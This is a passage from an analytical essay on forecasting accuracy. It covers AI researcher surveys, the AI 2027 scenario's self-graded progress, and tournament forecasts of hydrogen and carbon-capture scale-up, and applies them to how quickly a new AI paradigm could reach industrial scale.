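Neither group's members could individually beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule. A forecaster estimating scale-up time would benefit from collecting several separate estimates before making their own adjustments.

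It is hard to know whose estimate deserves more weight. People who did well on the short-term questions did not differ consistently from the others in their views about risks to humanity by 2100. Success at predicting test scores may also do little to show who understands the long-term prospects of a new paradigm.

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that repeatedly surveys AI researchers, asked them when AI would write a high-school essay good enough for a high grade. The median answer was 2026, but language models could do it reasonably well by 2023. In 2022 the researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later that date was 2047. Neither forecast can be checked yet, but a 13-year change in one year suggests that the answers were not very stable. They also depended heavily on wording, and the date was 2116 when the 2023 survey asked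 about machines taking over every occupation.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Byrnes contrasted with his own, erred in the opposite direction. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded the predictions for 2025 early the following year. It estimated that the things it could measure had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, although most of its descriptions of events were on schedule. At that pace,

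12 months of predicted progress: 12 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 18 months.

A forecast can therefore overestimate the pace of progress even in a field where most experts have underestimated it. The project graded its own work against less than a year of events, so the 65 percent is rough. It also covers a period when the main developers already had frameworks, chips, staff and money.

### Forecasting growth in an industry

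These studies scored forecasts of budgets, decisions, the arrival of inventions or the abilities of AI systems, but none scored forecasts of how long an AI paradigm would take to reach industrial scale. Because ability is separate from industrial scale, errors in forecasts of AI benchmark results do not show whether forecasts of scale-up time would be too long or too short.

Two of the tournament's questions about climate technology come closer. Engineers already knew how to make hydrogen with renewable electricity and how to remove carbon dioxide directly from the air. The uncertainty was over how quickly companies could make these methods cheap and build enough plants. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters were much too optimistic:

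| In 2024 | Outcome | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, tonnes a year | 10,000 | 320,000 | 600,000 |

For carbon capture, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. Many of the same people had been too pessimistic about AI progress, so a general tendency to expect fast or slow technological change does not fully explain the errors.

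These are only two questions, and a chemical plant is a poor model for software, which a company can copy in seconds. The comparison is most useful for a paradigm that needs new hardware, because companies would have to design the chips, find factory capacity and connect new buildings to the grid. Forecasters could then make the same mistake as they did with carbon capture. A method that runs well on existing GPUs would avoid most of that construction.
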